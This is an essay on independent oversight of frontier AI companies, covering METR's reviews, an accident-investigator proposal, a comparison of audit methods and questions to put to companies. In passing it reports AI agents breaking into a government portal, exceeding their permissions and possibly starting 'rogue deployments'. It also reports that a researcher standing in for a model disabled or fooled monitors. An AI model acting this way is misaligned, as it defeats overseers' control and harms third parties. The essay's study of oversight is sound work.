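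METR had said in July that a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, The Decoder reports. OpenAI provided most of the transcripts, conversations with nine researchers and access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model or the training data. Investigators could therefore explain much more about what the agents had done than about how OpenAI had come to train agents that would do it.

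METR defends the arrangement mainly as a precedent. OpenAI didn't have to let anyone in, and it answered questions during a busy period while its own investigation was still under way. The researchers stand by their findings, but they admit they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their judgement calls on drafting and redactions. The precedent is a fair reason for accepting the terms, since the likely alternative was no visit at all. But the researchers' admission confirms that a company can influence a report without paying for it or vetoing it.

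In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge which evaluators are good. This is a better safeguard than trusting the evaluator. She thinks careful readers of the OpenAI report can interpret it about as well as she can, even though METR did not publish its prompts or code. METR's November assessment of Anthropic falls well short of that standard because so much of the evidence is missing.

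### The case for an accident investigator

In September Amodei promised to give evaluators such as METR continuing access to Anthropic, and compared them with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to turn down the audit.

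METR's record partly answers the charge that it is too close to the companies it reviews. In May, for example, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a company can end METR's access, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

Air accident investigators have authority that METR lacks. In the United States, an airline must report a crash to the National Transportation Safety Board immediately and preserve the wreckage. The board decides what to examine, can demand documents and testimony, and can publish without the airline's approval. An equivalent body for AI could have asked why OpenAI's staff let the run continue on 27 June, and required OpenAI to keep the research model available for testing. Legal powers have already helped in California, where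 the attorney general's investigators learned of dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed.

Politicians and campaigners have also sought more scrutiny. Common Dreams, a news site, reported calls for a deeper probe of the July accident, and TechSpot reported that the Senate was investigating OpenAI. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing on rogue AI on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Senators currently get many of those facts from METR, which depends on companies for access.

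The comparison with aviation has limits. AI accidents can be harder to notice than plane crashes, and nobody can investigate an accident that hasn't been noticed. OpenAI took about two months to discover that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government portal. Staff might also speak less freely to an official with legal powers than they did to METR. Aviation law partly addresses this by keeping the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, and a law on AI accidents could do the same.

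### Other ways to look inside

An accident investigator would still arrive after the harm. The other methods in the table could, at least in principle, find problems earlier.

| Method | Independence | Timing | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | No payment and no company approval of the final report, but companies could leave silently | Periodic, whatever the release dates | Companies that decline or leave, redacted evidence |
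| Outside tests of one model | Testers need the company's permission while the model is private | Usually near release | Models the company doesn't offer, how staff use them |
| Evaluators based at the company | At Anthropic, no veto over conclusions, but some redactions and revocable access | Continuous | Whatever they aren't shown or lack time to examine |
| Internal audit | Auditors are employees, ideally reporting to the board | Continuous | Findings that never leave the company |
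| External audit | The company usually chooses and pays the auditor | Often yearly | Subjects outside the contract, changes between audits |
| Government inspectors on site | Legal right of access, no income from the company | Continuous | Political pressure, scarce expertise |
| Whistleblowers | Free of management's control, but at personal risk | Unpredictable | Anything the person didn't see |

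METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most promising precedent for outside checks on models in the interval. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

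The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March and was not tied to any release, so it included 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff received Mythos Preview. An assessment timed to the model's announcement would have come six weeks later. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that reviewing a whole company periodically is a much better way to assess misalignment than reviewing one model when it is released. The report on the assessment came out on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so the risk may already have risen by the time the report was published.

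The companies could not block the final report, but they could redact or anonymise their own information. METR mentioned this only when it thought a redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Any company could also leave without public notice before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started the process and dropped out when the results looked bad. METR concedes that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report doesn't show which one is the most careful.

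Outside tests of single models depend even more on permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of AI models since 2023. METR did only three of them without a developer's involvement, all on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. Testers can't download an unreleased model, so they need the developer's cooperation. The timing of tests also often depends on the product launch. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 26 June, the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6.

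Evaluators based at a company can study how it uses a model as well as what the model can do. Since October, Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require some redactions, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that it cannot veto METR's conclusions. Under older terms, Anthropic could have stopped Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) from publishing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was based only on the company's internal risk report. It neither did so nor redacted anything. But when a company can veto a review, readers see only the reviews it has allowed, so removing the veto is a substantial improvement.

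Access can let outsiders find weaknesses that a company's own description doesn't reveal. Anthropic could truthfully say that it monitored its agents for severe misbehaviour, but in the spring a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of those monitors and related security systems from the inside and found several new vulnerabilities. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attacks almost immediately, and METR concluded that current models would find the same attacks very hard to carry out.

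Access also creates new risks, because thieves may attack the evaluator instead of the company. In March attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses (METR 2026). An evaluator with access to several companies would be an especially attractive target.

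Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well, because it takes no payment for this work. Operational independence is more doubtful for evaluators who use the company's desks, equipment and free tokens, although it is hard to see how they could study internal use from anywhere else.

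Audits suit narrower questions, such as whether the company held a promised review or closed old accounts. External auditors can publish an opinion, whereas the public might never hear what internal auditors found. Reuters (2026) reported that in July six members of the House of Representatives proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models, with the Commerce Department accrediting the auditors. Accreditation would keep out incompetent auditors but would not by itself stop a company from picking the most lenient accredited auditor. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists favours would have less reason to please a developer, because their agreements with federal sponsors restrict outside work.

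Kwon and Casper's comparison with nuclear plants suggests a stronger arrangement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at operating plants, where they can watch the work and examine records, and has traditionally rotated them every few years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An inspector at an AI company could confirm a start date or see who has access to the weights without waiting for an invitation. But nuclear inspectors check plants against detailed technical standards, and few such standards exist for AI. Cotra similarly thinks, in the case of audits, that researchers need to produce far more evidence about the danger before anyone can write good standards or verify that companies meet them. The lack of standards is a reason to give early inspectors broad access and expect modest results, but inspections needn't wait for standards, since inspectors could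 start with simple facts like dates and permissions.

Whistleblowers can reveal information that every official method misses. In November, employees told Axios that their companies could not contain some internal models, revealing a dispute that no risk report had made public. But these employees chose what to disclose and when, and an anonymous account is most useful when an inspector or a court can use it to decide which records to demand.

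### Questions to put to a company

Cotra finds companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove. A good question therefore requires a date, a number, or a yes or no, so that an evaluator, a court or a later leak could disprove the answer.

- Do staff use any model that is more capable than the best one the company has announced? A yes gives away very little to rivals. A refusal to answer would leave the public where it was before Anthropic disclosed Model 2.
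- On what date did the hundredth employee get access to the model? The number is arbitrary, but it gives a company that widened access gradually a date it can look up.
- May the model change live code, start training runs or work overnight without a person watching? The company should answer for the version that staff use, not the one it sells.
- When did an outside team last try to steal the weights, what access did it start with, and did the company's staff notice?
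- How many times did a model exceed its permissions in the past three months, how many of those cases has the company published, and what share of its logs did it search? The count means little without the share, because a company that searches nothing will find nothing.
- Who chose the questions, dates and data for the latest outside review, and could the reviewers run the model themselves?
- Could the company have stopped the review, or left it, without the public knowing? If it could, readers should ask whether any earlier review ended that way.
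- Did the company remove evidence that the reviewers considered important, and has anyone outside both organisations read the full version? In the case of METR's November report, a parliamentary committee asked to see what was missing, and Anthropic said no.
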